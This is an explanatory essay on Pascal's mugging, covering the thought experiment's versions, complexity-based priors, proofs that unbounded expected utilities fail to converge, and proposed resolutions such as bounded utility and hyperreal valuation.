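# Pascal's mugging and the conflict between decision theory and principles of belief

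## The mugger's offer and the principles it tests

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks someone for a few dollars and promises an astronomically large good in return, but offers no evidence. Hardly anyone thinks the person ought to pay. Yet under the standard rules for belief, the person cannot treat the promise as improbable enough to ignore, and under the standard rule for choice, even a minute chance of a large enough good is worth more than a few dollars. Both sets of rules are well supported in ordinary use, but together they imply that the person should pay. Since 2007, philosophers and others have argued about which set to give up, and about whether anyone can keep both when the stakes are extreme.

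The name and the case come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, a number far larger than any in physics. The threat presupposes that our world is a computer simulation and that the stranger can reach the machine running it. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) changed the threat to an offer to save the people for five dollars. The same reasoning applies to both versions.

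Yudkowsky was sure that he should refuse to pay. "I'd sooner question my grasp of 'rationality' than give five dollars", he wrote in 2007. But he could not explain where the calculation goes wrong. He wanted an explanation because a machine programmed to maximise expected utility would pay if the calculation favoured paying, whereas a person can dismiss the stranger.

### A wallet for a quintillion happy days

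The version best known among philosophers is a three-page dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009). In it, a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will return the next day with ten times its contents, or 100 livres. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep this promise at about 1 in 1,000. The mugger then raises his offer to 2,000 times the contents, or 20,000 livres, and argues that the expected return now favours Pascal. Pascal sensibly refuses. His estimate of 1 in 1,000 was for the promise of 100 livres, and he thinks the larger promise is less likely to be kept because he doubts that the mugger even has 20,000 livres.

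The mugger gets round that defence by claiming to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, with magical powers that let him deliver any finite amount of happiness he chooses to promise. Pascal puts the probability of this at one in a quadrillion (10^15), and the probability that the mugger both has the powers and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion (10^16). This commits Pascal to the same probability for promises of every size, so the mugger only has to choose how much to promise.

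The wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal, which the two men agree to call 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair:

(1/10^16) × 10^16 − 1 = 0

The mugger, feeling generous, offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) instead:

(1/10^16) × 10^18 − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

These sums are expected utilities. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and an option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges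 to it.

Bostrom's Pascal says that his utility function is unbounded, meaning that it has no upper limit. He also says that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, which makes his utility linear. The mugger remarks that linearity is convenient for him but that he could manage without it, and he is right. Suppose each further happy day counted for less than the one before, so that utility grew only with the number of digits in the total. A promise of 10^18 days would then be a poor bargain, but the mugger could instead promise a number of days that has 10^18 digits. Only an upper limit on utility would stop him from naming a prize that is good enough.

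### How improbable may a claim be?

Pascal chooses his probabilities arbitrarily, and an obvious reply is that he should have chosen a smaller one. The rules for belief determine whether he may do so.

On the Bayesian account, which most of this debate takes for granted, a person starts with a probability for each hypothesis, its prior, and revises it as evidence comes in. Bayes's theorem fixes the size of the revision. In terms of odds it reads:

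odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying starting odds of 1 to 99 by a likelihood ratio of 99 gives even odds. Odds that start at zero stay at zero, whatever the evidence.

The theorem does not specify where priors come from. The usual starting point is Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations, but it needs a measure of simplicity, and the length of an English sentence is a bad one. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Occam's Razor*, uses lightning as an example. "Thor was angry" is a short explanation only because speaker and listener already share the concept of anger, which stands for the workings of an entire mind. A computer program that simulated Thor would be enormously longer than one that simulated Maxwell's equations, the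 laws of electricity and magnetism.

This suggests measuring a hypothesis by the shortest computer program that generates its predictions. Ray Solomonoff founded a general theory of prediction on the idea in 1964. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, write the resulting prior for a hypothesis h as

P(h) = 2^−K(h)

where K(h), the Kolmogorov complexity of h, is the length of that shortest program in bits. Each extra bit halves the probability. This is the complexity penalty.

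Each extra bit in a hypothesis's program halves its prior probability because a smaller penalty would eventually lead you to conclude that every fair coin had been rigged to land in exactly the order it did. Suppose a coin lands HTTHHT. The hypothesis that someone rigged it to produce that sequence fits the result 64 times better than the hypothesis of a fair coin, which gives the sequence a probability of only 1/64. But the program for the rigged coin needs six extra bits to store the sequence, so its prior probability is 64 times lower, which exactly cancels the better fit.

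Ordinary evidence can overcome a large complexity penalty. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts with a probability of 1 in 2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576, and needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a million to one to reach even odds. *Pascal's Muggle* gives the example of flipping a coin 20 times and writing down the result. You then firmly believe in a sequence to which you would have given less than one chance in a million a minute earlier. This belief is justified because what you saw was more than a million times likelier if the coin fell that way than if it did not. In general, a hypothesis with K bits of complexity needs about K bits of evidence, and people take in evidence quickly.

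Rathmanner and Hutter stress that every computable hypothesis gets a prior above zero. They trace this to Epicurus, who advised against discarding any theory consistent with the observations. The priors also sum to no more than one, as probabilities must.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses two known weaknesses of the scheme. The prior depends on which machine runs the programs, and nobody can compute it. Neither weakness helps much against the mugger. Switching from one reasonable machine to another changes K by at most the length of a translating program, which is a fixed number of bits however large the promised prize. The mugger also doesn't need the exact value of K, because any program that describes his scenario, however clumsy, sets an upper limit on K and so a lower limit on the probability.

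### A googol lives and a googolplex

The mugger's advantage is that a very large number can have a very short description. Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation, in which each added arrow repeats the operation before it, makes this vivid:

- 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 threes high

A small program can compute the third of these, given unlimited time and memory, so the number adds only a little to a hypothesis's complexity penalty. The rest of the story adds more. "I run this world as a simulation" is a short sentence, as is "Thor was angry", but a full specification has to cover the laws of the higher universe and the state of mind that leads its inhabitant to make the offer.

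That penalty is enough reason to refuse a moderately large prize. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googol (10^100) lives. Since 2^−332 is roughly 10^−100, any scenario that takes more than 332 bits to specify has a prior below one in a googol, so the expected gain is less than one life. Specifying a universe, a mind and a motive quite plausibly takes far more than 332 bits. If it takes 1,000, the prior is about 10^−301 and the expected gain is about 10^−201 lives, which is too little to justify paying five dollars.

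If the mugger instead offers a googolplex lives, which is 10 raised to the power of a googol, his story needs only one more exponentiation. Allowing 20 bits for that lowers the prior from 10^−301 to about 10^−307, while the prize grows from a number with a hundred zeros to one with a googol zeros. The expected gain would fall back to one life only if the scenario took more than a googol bits to specify. *Pascal's Muggle* points out that a googol is a hundred billion billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe. Since the mugger told his story in a sentence, nobody can seriously maintain that it is so complicated.

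| Size of the prize | Complexity that would cut the expected gain to one unit |
|---|---|
| 10^18 (Bostrom's happy days) | about 60 bits |
| 10^80 (atoms within range of telescopes) | about 266 bits |
| 10^100 (a googol) | about 332 bits |
| 10^(10^100) (a googolplex) | about 3.3 × 10^100 bits |
| 3↑↑↑3 | more bits than a tower of 7,625,597,484,986 threes |

The penalty reduces the probability exponentially with the length of the description, so a prize whose size involves two or more exponentiations can grow faster than its probability shrinks. Yudkowsky therefore complained that Bostrom's figure was too small. He would readily assign a probability below one in 10^18 to a random person controlling a simulation, and sixty bits of complexity are enough to justify that. He is right about the number, but the dialogue's argument still works because Bostrom's mugger claims he can deliver any finite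 amount and can raise his offer as often as he likes.

One could penalise a hypothesis for the computation its world requires as well as for its length, so that worlds needing vast amounts of computation start out improbable. Yudkowsky considered this in 2007 and called it a hack. The penalty would also favour the view that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because the backdrop takes less memory to compute, even though astronomers have good reason to believe the galaxies are real.

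### Five principles

The trouble does not depend on the details of Solomonoff's prior. Five more general principles are enough to produce it:

1. **Expected utility.** Choose the option with the highest expected utility.
2. **Unbounded utility.** For any outcome, some other outcome is as many times better as you like.
3. **Open-mindedness.** No hypothesis that someone can describe starts out so improbable that evidence could never make it credible.
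4. **Updating.** Beliefs change only in response to evidence, by Bayes's theorem.
5. **Independence from stakes.** How probable a hypothesis is does not depend on how much good or harm turns on it.

Take a mugger who promises to save N lives. By open-mindedness, the hypothesis that he will do so if paid, and not otherwise, has some probability that evidence could in principle raise to a respectable level. The evidence that a human being can gather in a lifetime has a limited strength, so this sets a floor under the probability. Independence from stakes forbids sinking through the floor just because N is large, and updating forbids marking the probability down afterwards because the conclusion is unwelcome. Unbounded utility then guarantees a prize so good that even the floor probability of getting it is worth more than five dollars. By the first principle, you pay. (The argument also assumes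 that paying carries no matching risk of an equally vast harm, an assumption that some critics attack.)

Each of the five principles is attractive by itself. The usual argument for unbounded utility is that saving another million lives seems to matter however many people already exist elsewhere. A person who gave a true claim a prior of zero could never learn it, even with the proof in front of them, and a prior too small for any possible evidence to overcome has the same effect. Independence from stakes also seems sensible, since whether a lottery ticket wins doesn't depend on what its owner would do with the money. The principle still allows the size of a promise to count as evidence. Liars have a motive to exaggerate, so Pascal could reasonably doubt the promise of 20,000 livres more than the promise of 100. It rules out disbelieving a claim merely because a great deal would follow if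 it were true.

Any solution therefore has to drop or weaken at least one of the five principles. The leverage penalty, for example, gives up the fifth, because it divides a hypothesis's probability by the number of people whom you alone could affect if it were true. A solution also has to do more than justify refusing the stranger. Yudkowsky came to see the mugging as a symptom of a wider problem, which is that the sums that define expected utility may not converge when utilities can grow faster than probabilities shrink.

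### Pascal's wager and ordinary high stakes

Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's wager, an older argument with a different structure. In *The Wager*, Pascal urged his readers to bet on God's existence because they would be risking a finite stake for "an infinity of an infinitely happy life to gain". Infinity times any positive probability is still infinity, so a one in two chance of the reward has the same expected value as a one in 10^16 chance. The infinite reward makes the wager powerful but also easy to resist. For every god who rewards belief, a sceptic can imagine another who punishes it, such as the "Professor God" of Yudkowsky's 2007 post, who admits only atheists to heaven. Since all the rewards are infinite, the sceptic cannot use arithmetic to rank them. A critic can also reject the wager by rejecting infinite utilities altogether.

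Neither reply carries over directly, because the mugger deals in finite numbers. Finite numbers do not all tie, and rival finite possibilities would cancel only if they balanced almost perfectly. Bostrom's Pascal confesses at the last moment to doubts about the mathematics of infinity, but the mugger assures him that his own powers are "strictly finite" and asks again for the wallet.

People are more often confused in the other direction, about choices with large stakes and ordinary probabilities. Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, describes people who hear of a huge payoff, notice the resemblance to Pascal's wager, and infer that the probability must be tiny. His example is cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Someone may reasonably think its chances are poor, but that conclusion needs an argument about freezing and brains, not just the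 size of the reward.

Yudkowsky (2013) describes a historical case in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*. When the physicist Leo Szilard was trying to interest Enrico Fermi in the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, Fermi called it remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote when it means that we may die of it. Rabi's reasoning is not Pascalian, because a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe deserves attention on any sane view. Yudkowsky objects that known physics gave Fermi no reason to go as low as ten per cent.

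Small contributions to large efforts are harder to classify. One more dollar given to a big project may raise its chance of success by a minute amount, so a donor who calculates the dollar's value multiplies a tiny probability by a large benefit, as the mugger invites Pascal to do. Yudkowsky denies that this is a case of Pascal's wager as long as the whole project has a serious chance of success. The distinction seems sound because, unlike the probability that the mugger will keep his promise, the donor's tiny probability is a share of a larger one that has independent support.

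By 2013 Yudkowsky regretted having coined the phrase "Pascal's mugging". He complained in *Pascal's Muggle* that people were applying it whenever a high-stakes charitable appeal made them feel mugged, whether or not anyone thought the probability was low. That complaint does not apply to every later extension of the idea. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a new mugger approaches Pascal's descendant and cites research on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) instead of appealing to magic and the Seventh Dimension. The victim still has a very low credence in what the mugger tells him, so the case is still a Pascal's mugging.

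## Why expected utility stops converging

The problem arises even if no mugger makes an offer. The complexity penalty leaves some probability for every hypothesis that a computer program can express, including the hypothesis that a being outside the universe will save 3↑↑↑3 lives if you scratch your nose in the next minute. An option's expected utility is a sum over all these hypotheses. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky explained that scenarios with a probability of around 2^−100, in which some trivial act affects 3↑↑4 people, would outweigh every ordinary consideration, and even less probable scenarios with 3↑↑5 people would outweigh those. The sum therefore doesn't converge, so the expected utility of paying the mugger is undefined, as is that of refusing or staying at home.

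### Forecasting rain and counting lives

The same prior causes no such trouble when used to make predictions. Suppose there are infinitely many hypotheses and hypothesis n has probability 1/2^n, so the probabilities add up to 1. It will rain tomorrow if the true hypothesis is odd-numbered and stay dry if it is even-numbered. Suppose also that an act would save 2^(n²) lives if hypothesis n is true.

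| Hypothesis | Probability | Chance of rain if true | Running total, rain | Lives saved if true | Probability × lives | Running total, lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.625 | 512 | 64 | 69 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.625 | 65,536 | 4,096 | 4,165 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1 | 0.656 | 33,554,432 | 1,048,576 | 1,052,741 |

The forecast for rain approaches two thirds. A forecaster who stops after five hypotheses leaves out hypotheses with a total probability of 1/32. Because each hypothesis gives rain a probability between 0 and 1, the omitted ones can change the forecast by at most 1/32. After twenty hypotheses, the possible error is below one in a million.

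The count of lives has no such limit. The sixth hypothesis alone contributes about 1.07 billion, a thousand times more than the first five together, and the seventh contributes far more than the sixth. Wherever someone stops adding, the contributions they leave out are far larger than the total so far.

Solomonoff's prior is very good at prediction. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) describes its central result, which is that if a computable process generates the data, the prior's predictions converge rapidly to the correct probabilities. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) adds that someone using the prior can't expect to make many more errors than someone who knew the true probabilities. The prior therefore predicts well even though expected utilities calculated with it can diverge, which happens only when the quantities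 being weighed have no upper limit.

It also prevents us from comparing acts. Suppose the odd-numbered hypotheses favour one act and the even-numbered ones favour another, each by the number of lives in the table. The first act's running advantage is then 1, −3, 61, −4,035, 1,044,541 and so on. The favoured act changes with each hypothesis we add, and further calculation would not make the verdict more reliable.

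### De Blanc's proof

The fast growth in the number of lives in the table is stipulated, but expected utility also fails to converge under a realistic prior. Peter de Blanc (2007) proved this in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* for any unbounded utility function that a computer could calculate.

His model of the world is a function that takes in a whole number, representing the agent's action, and returns another, representing the outcome. The agent has tried finitely many actions and remembers what happened. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

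- **Hypotheses.** The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far.
- **A floor under the probabilities.** Number all computer programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. Some computable rule takes a program's number and returns a positive figure no higher than the probability of the hypothesis that the program expresses. The complexity penalty provides such a rule, because anyone can read off a program's length.
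- **Utility.** Utilities have no limit in size, and for any number you name, a computer can find an outcome whose utility is at least that large. (The utility may be negative; only its size matters.)

Now take an action k that the agent has not tried. The proof has four steps.

1. Let B(x) be the largest number that any of the programs 0 to x returns when given k, ignoring programs that run forever. B resembles the Busy Beaver numbers, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962 and which measure how much a program of a given size can do before it halts.
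2. B overtakes every computable function infinitely often. Suppose some computable function f kept level with B from some point onwards. Adding a constant to f would give a computable function F that is larger than B everywhere. A standard result, the recursion theorem, lets a programmer write a program that makes use of its own number. So there is a program, number p, that returns F(p). But B(p) is at least as large as anything program p returns, so B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts the claim that F is larger.
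3. Each program n that halts when given k yields a hypothesis about the world. For actions the agent has tried, the hypothesis repeats the known outcomes. For any other action, it runs program n on k, takes the resulting number, and searches for an outcome with at least that much utility. The hypothesis fits all the data, so the agent must give it a positive probability, and the rule for floors applies to it.
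4. Let 1/q(x) be the lowest floor among the hypotheses built from programs 0 to x. Since q is computable, B(x) is larger than q(x) for infinitely many x. Each time, one of these hypotheses has a utility of size B(x) or more and a probability of at least 1/q(x), so the product of the two is at least 1 in size.

A series with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more cannot converge. But if every utility lies between −b and b, the sum does too, because the probabilities add up to at most 1. A computable utility function therefore has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

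The proof works because a short program can return a colossal number, and there is no general way to tell from the program how large that number will be. A penalty that depends only on the description therefore cannot offset the size of the number. A reader commenting on Christiano (2022), *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, suggested a shorter argument for the same conclusion, using the St Petersburg gamble. In that gamble the prize doubles with each further coin flip, so the expected value is infinite although every prize is finite. A short program can pick a target utility at random with those odds and then search for an outcome that reaches it. Solomonoff's prior gives this program a fixed positive weight, and any positive chance of playing the gamble has infinite expected value.

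Subtracting one action's utilities from another's doesn't help either. Some computable hypotheses assign an enormous utility to action k and an ordinary one to action j. If the third step uses only such hypotheses, the series of utility differences between k and j diverges too.

### An agent with a past

An agent in the 2007 model makes only one choice. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that experience does not eliminate the extravagant hypotheses even when an agent acts repeatedly and learns, as real agents do. In the 2009 model, the agent and its environment take turns, with the agent acting and the environment returning a perception. A policy chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far, and utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions.

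De Blanc constructs environments that reproduce the agent's history exactly and only then start to deliver a sequence of enormous utility. Since such an environment was certain to produce the data the agent has seen, Bayes's theorem gives

P(environment | data) = P(environment) / P(data) ≥ P(environment)

Learning can only make these environments more probable. If utility has no upper limit, and a computer can find sequences that are provably as good as you like, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If the same holds for bad outcomes, the expected utility is undefined.

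De Blanc considered one of his own assumptions philosophically doubtful. An agent whose utility depends on perceptions is like someone who cares about seeing their family happy and not about whether the family is happy. The blogger kaarelh, in *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)*, avoids this assumption by counting lives directly. He imagines a program that has all your past observations written into it, calculates m↑↑↑m for some number m, and then simulates that many long and happy human lives. Its length is C + log₂ m bits, where C is vast but the same for every m. The prior is therefore roughly 2^−C/m, and the contribution to expected utility is roughly

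2^−C × (m↑↑↑m) / m

If a lifetime of observations takes a trillion bits to write down, the first factor is about 10^(−300,000,000,000). When m is 3, the number of lives is a tower of more than seven trillion threes, which is far more than enough to outweigh that factor, and each later term is larger than the one before. The example also makes doubtful assumptions. It treats the universe as a computation with a separate workspace whose contents don't count as real, which kaarelh admits is a "potentially weird metaphysical claim", and it assumes that a repeated life is worth as much as a new one.

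### What the proofs depend on

De Blanc's theorems rest on weak assumptions. The agent's prior need not be Solomonoff's, or even computable, as long as it has a positive computable lower bound. Utility need not be linear, as long as it is unbounded and computable. Switching to another prior or a nonlinear utility function that still meets these conditions therefore does not restore convergence.

One option is to consider fewer hypotheses. A commenter on Christiano's post observed that if physics limits the density of information and the region we can affect, only finitely many outcomes are possible, and a finite sum always has a value. But we aren't certain of our physical theories. The sum stays finite only if we assign probability zero to every theory that allows larger worlds, which violates open-mindedness.

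A less obvious option is to let utility grow without limit but so slowly that no computer can track it. De Blanc's example is an agent that values a sequence of perceptions by its Kolmogorov complexity. No short program can produce a sequence of high complexity, so under this function a very good outcome is always improbable. With de Blanc's illustrative prior, which gives program number i a weight proportional to 2^−i, every policy then has a finite expected utility. Unbounded utility and convergence are therefore compatible in principle, but this approach is little use to anyone who values lives, because a googolplex happy lives can have a very short description.

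One could also drop the assumption that the probabilities have a computable lower bound. A prior that divided each hypothesis's probability by the size of its payoff would have no such bound, because the payoffs grow as fast as B. The leverage penalty relies on dropping this assumption, but it makes probabilities depend on the stakes.

De Blanc thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest remedy. Recent work on idealised agents still relies on bounded utility, though less directly. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter introduced in 2000 that maximises expected reward under a prior like Solomonoff's. The extended agent can pursue any continuous utility function. Continuity means roughly that events far enough in the future make hardly any difference to the total, and in the paper's setting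 it implies that the function is bounded.

Without continuity, a bound on utility doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at time t earns 1 − 1/t. The reward is always below 1, so every policy has a finite expected utility. But pressing one step later is always better than pressing now, and never pressing earns nothing.

### Infinite values that differ in size

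All these remedies change what the agent believes or values. In *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this is premature because the problem may be the number system. Standard mathematics assigns the same value, +∞, to every sum that grows without limit, so a St Petersburg gamble is worth the same as a one-half chance of playing it. Ord proposes using the hyperreal numbers instead, which add infinitesimals and infinitely many infinite values of different sizes to the real numbers.

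A hyperreal number is represented by an infinite sequence of ordinary numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number that Ord writes as ω. He evaluates an infinite sum as the hyperreal number represented by the sequence of its running totals. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3, …, so the sum is ω, while 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2ω. Taking 1 away from a single term lowers the total by exactly 1.

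In the St Petersburg gamble, a prize of 2^n has probability 1/2^n. Ord adds up the prizes' contributions to the expected value in order of prize size. Each prize contributes 1, and there are ⌊log₂ N⌋ prizes no larger than N (the brackets mean rounding down), so the gamble is worth ⌊log₂ ω⌋, which is infinite but much smaller than ω. A 50% chance of playing it is worth half as much. This removes a common argument for bounded utility, that without a bound we could not compare such gambles at all. Ord objects to adopting a bound to make them comparable, because it would also change how we rank ordinary finite outcomes.

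The method's result depends on the order in which outcomes are added. Adding up the same gamble by number of coin flips gives ω, while adding by size of prize gives ⌊log₂ ω⌋. Doubling every prize ought to double the gamble's value, but adding by size of prize gives 2⌊log₂ ω⌋ − 2 instead of 2⌊log₂ ω⌋. Ord suggests that adding up the outcomes by probability, from worst to best, might fix this. A commenter on Schmied's *A personal update on infinite ethics* raised the related objection that putting a single zero at the front of two streams of utility over time can turn a tie into an infinite difference. This objection matters here too, because a list of hypotheses has no natural order.

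Sums whose running totals alternate between positive and negative are harder still. Two sequences represent the same hyperreal if they agree at a "large" set of positions, and for every set of positions, either it or its complement must count as large. Mathematicians can prove that consistent ways of choosing the large sets exist, but nobody can fully specify one. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2, …, so the sum is positive and infinite if the odd positions count as large, and negative and infinite if the even ones do. Ord prefers the view that it is indeterminate whether such a sum is above zero. The comparison that ran 1, −3, 61, −4,035 also alternates in sign, so hyperreals would leave those two acts unranked.

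Ord also has to give up parts of standard decision theory, including the continuity axiom. This axiom implies that if you prefer A to B and B to C, then a small enough chance of A, with C otherwise, is worse than B. But if A is an outcome worth ω, B is the St Petersburg gamble and C is nothing, then on Ord's account any ordinary positive chance of A, however small, is better than B. When he presented the paper online, a reader pointed out that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used continuity as one of the axioms from which they derived the rule of maximising expected utility, and asked why anyone should keep the rule without it. Ord replied that he expected another justification to be available, but that this might need careful checking.

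He also gives up the principle that a gamble can't be worth more than every one of its possible prizes. A ticket for the St Petersburg gamble has infinite value on his account, even though it is certain to pay a finite amount. Christiano argues more generally that richer number systems don't remove the conflict between unbounded utility and basic principles of preference.

Fixing these convergence problems would not defeat the mugger's argument, because he offers a finite prize with a positive probability. When a sum has a finite value, Ord's method gives the same value to within an infinitesimal, so a one in 10^16 chance of 10^18 happy days is still worth 100 happy days. The method is also fanatical, meaning that any chance of a good enough outcome, however tiny, can outweigh a sure good. Ord acknowledges that, on his theory, any ordinary positive chance of an infinite good beats every finite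 good. He notes that Bostrom's dialogue raises much the same trouble with finite numbers, so he doubts that a better treatment of infinity will solve it. His best guess is that the answer lies in how much morality can demand of us, and that it may sometimes be permissible to choose an option that is not the best. Pascal could then keep his wallet without doing wrong, even if paying the mugger would be the better choice.

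## What a satisfactory resolution has to do

Whether Ord's suggestion resolves the problem depends on what a resolution has to do. A policy of refusing all offers from strangers in alleys would block the mugger, but it is harder to block him without disrupting beliefs and choices that were already reasonable. Six requirements cover most of what critics have asked for.

| | Requirement | Test case |
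|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expected utilities, or whatever replaces them, must rank the options | Can you still choose between a Chinese meal and a pizza? |
| 2 | Strong evidence must be able to change the belief | The mugger rearranges the constellations on request. Do you think again? |
| 3 | Beliefs must stay calibrated and serve for every bet | Would you stake your house against a penny that the mugger is lying? |
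| 4 | The correction needs a reason besides blocking the mugger | Would anyone have adopted it before hearing his offer? |
| 5 | Ordinary long shots must keep their weight | Should anybody look out for asteroids? |
| 6 | The rule must not lead to predictable loss over a series of choices | Will you pay for a journey when you already know you will turn back at the door? |

The six requirements do not include the five principles that generate the mugging, because those principles cannot all be kept. A resolution could meet all six requirements and still reject unbounded utility, for example.

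### A ranking, and beliefs that can move

The choice of dinner comes from the philosopher Alan Hájek. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he imagined giving some small credence to ending the evening with the Pasadena game, a gamble that has no expected value. Any plan for the evening that includes some chance of playing the game has no expected value either, so expected utility cannot rank the Chinese restaurant against the pizzeria.

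A ranking does not require a number for every option. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes Lin, who values money linearly and buys a ticket for the St Petersburg gamble. Her ticket is better than one that pays out only if heads comes up within the first n flips. That lesser ticket is worth n dollars, so hers is worth more than n dollars, whatever n is. But her ticket is certain to pay a finite sum, so anything worth more than every finite sum (true love, perhaps) is worth more than the ticket. No price is therefore right for the ticket. Lin can still make choices about it, because she can rank it above any amount of cash and below true love.

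A useful rule may leave some pairs of options unranked. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes replacing expected utility with stochastic dominance, which favours one option over another only if the first is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. This rule alone leaves a great many choices open, but Tarsney argues that our uncertainty about the value of the rest of the world settles many of them. Russell and Isaacs, by contrast, assume that a rational person can compare any two options. The requirement that a rule be useful is most plausible if it allows some gaps among exotic gambles but none among everyday choices.

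Hájek opposes the requirement about evidence more reluctantly. Suppose a stranger offers you the St Petersburg gamble. If you give any positive probability to the offer being genuine, even one in a googolplex, the offer has infinite expected value, a result Hájek calls practically irrational. If you give it a probability of zero, you treat something conceivable as impossible without decisive evidence, which he calls theoretically irrational. When the interviewer pressed him on how to live with this, he said, "for practical purposes, I think you have to be dogmatic".

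The dilemma is less stark with the mugger, because his prize is finite. A small enough positive probability makes his offer worthless, and that probability can still rise in response to evidence, such as the constellations starting to move. Whether it can rise far enough depends on how strong the evidence available to a human can be.

Calibration matters because a probability should guide more than the one decision to refuse the mugger. If someone is well calibrated, the things to which they give one chance in a thousand happen about once in a thousand times. Nobody can check this directly at one in a googolplex, but other bets can reveal whether a person really holds such a belief. Suppose you turn the mugger down because you give his story that probability. A trustworthy bystander then offers you a penny if the story is false, in return for your house if it is true. Your expected loss is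 the value of your house divided by a googolplex, which is far less than a penny, so you should accept this bet and the same bet on every similar story. If you hesitate, you don't hold the belief that you gave as your reason for refusing.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives probabilities from a person's preferences among bets. One of its axioms is that the size of the prize must not affect which of two events you would rather bet on. That axiom rules out keeping the minute probability for the mugger's offer and using an ordinary one for the bystander's.

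### What makes a correction ad hoc

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue in a way that brings out what is wrong with a made-to-measure probability. Their Pascal won't name one probability for every promise. Instead he offers a formula for the chance that the mugger would deliver x days of bliss:

1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000))

Pascal thinks the probability that the mugger will deliver x promised days of life is below 1/(1,000,000x). His expected gain is therefore less than a millionth of a day however large x is, so he keeps his wallet. He also guesses that the mugger will promise x days with probability 1/2^x.

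The mugger then says his Boss guarantees that whenever he would promise x days, 2^x of his colleagues are silently promising the same. The number of colleagues exactly cancels the factor of 1/2^x. This leaves an infinite series whose terms approach one millionth of a day, so it diverges. Pascal thinks the story has only one chance in 1,000 quadrillion of being true, but dividing an infinite total by 1,000 quadrillion leaves it infinite. He therefore replaces x with 2^x in his formula, which makes the total finite and tiny again.

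The mugger asks what independent reason there is for the new formula. Pascal admits that he has no clear idea what it should look like, except that it must stop the sum diverging. This makes his change ad hoc. The formula works mathematically and might even be correct, but its only support is that it gives the verdict Pascal wanted. He adopted it after hearing the offer, and he will need another when the Boss improves her terms. He considers refusing to state any odds, but he has no independent reason for that either, and it makes him wonder whether he can give probabilities for anything.

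Pascal's doubt in Bostrom's original that the mugger had 20,000 livres was different. It also let him keep his wallet, but a moneylender with no stake in the matter would have shared it.

### Belief first, choice second

The charge of being ad hoc rests on a more general view that evidence and argument should settle how likely the mugger's story is before anyone asks what to do about it. Someone who chooses a prior to avoid having to pay is reasoning backwards, like a homeowner who decides that a flood is less likely because she cannot afford insurance.

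The best reply is that a bad decision can be evidence that a prior was wrong. Nobody measures a prior directly. Bostrom's Pascal more or less made up his figure of one in 10 quadrillion, and he should be much more confident that handing over the wallet is a mistake than that this figure is right. When premises lead to a conclusion you are confident is false, you have reason to doubt the premises.

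People also judge priors by their consequences in ordinary cases. Suppose you gave every possible sequence of 100 coin tosses the same prior. After seeing 99 heads in a row, you would still have to give the next toss an even chance of landing heads. We reject that prior as a general guide because someone who used it could never learn from experience. We accept Occam's razor on similar grounds, because it permits learning and any attempt to justify it from past experience assumes that the past is a guide to the future.

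A prior that prevents learning produces bad predictions, which are plainly a fault in what someone believes. But the mugger's victim makes a bad choice, and the fault may lie in his rule for choosing. His confidence that he should not pay counts against the combination of his prior, utilities and decision rule, but it doesn't show which of them to change. Bounding his utilities would stop him from paying just as well as changing his prior would.

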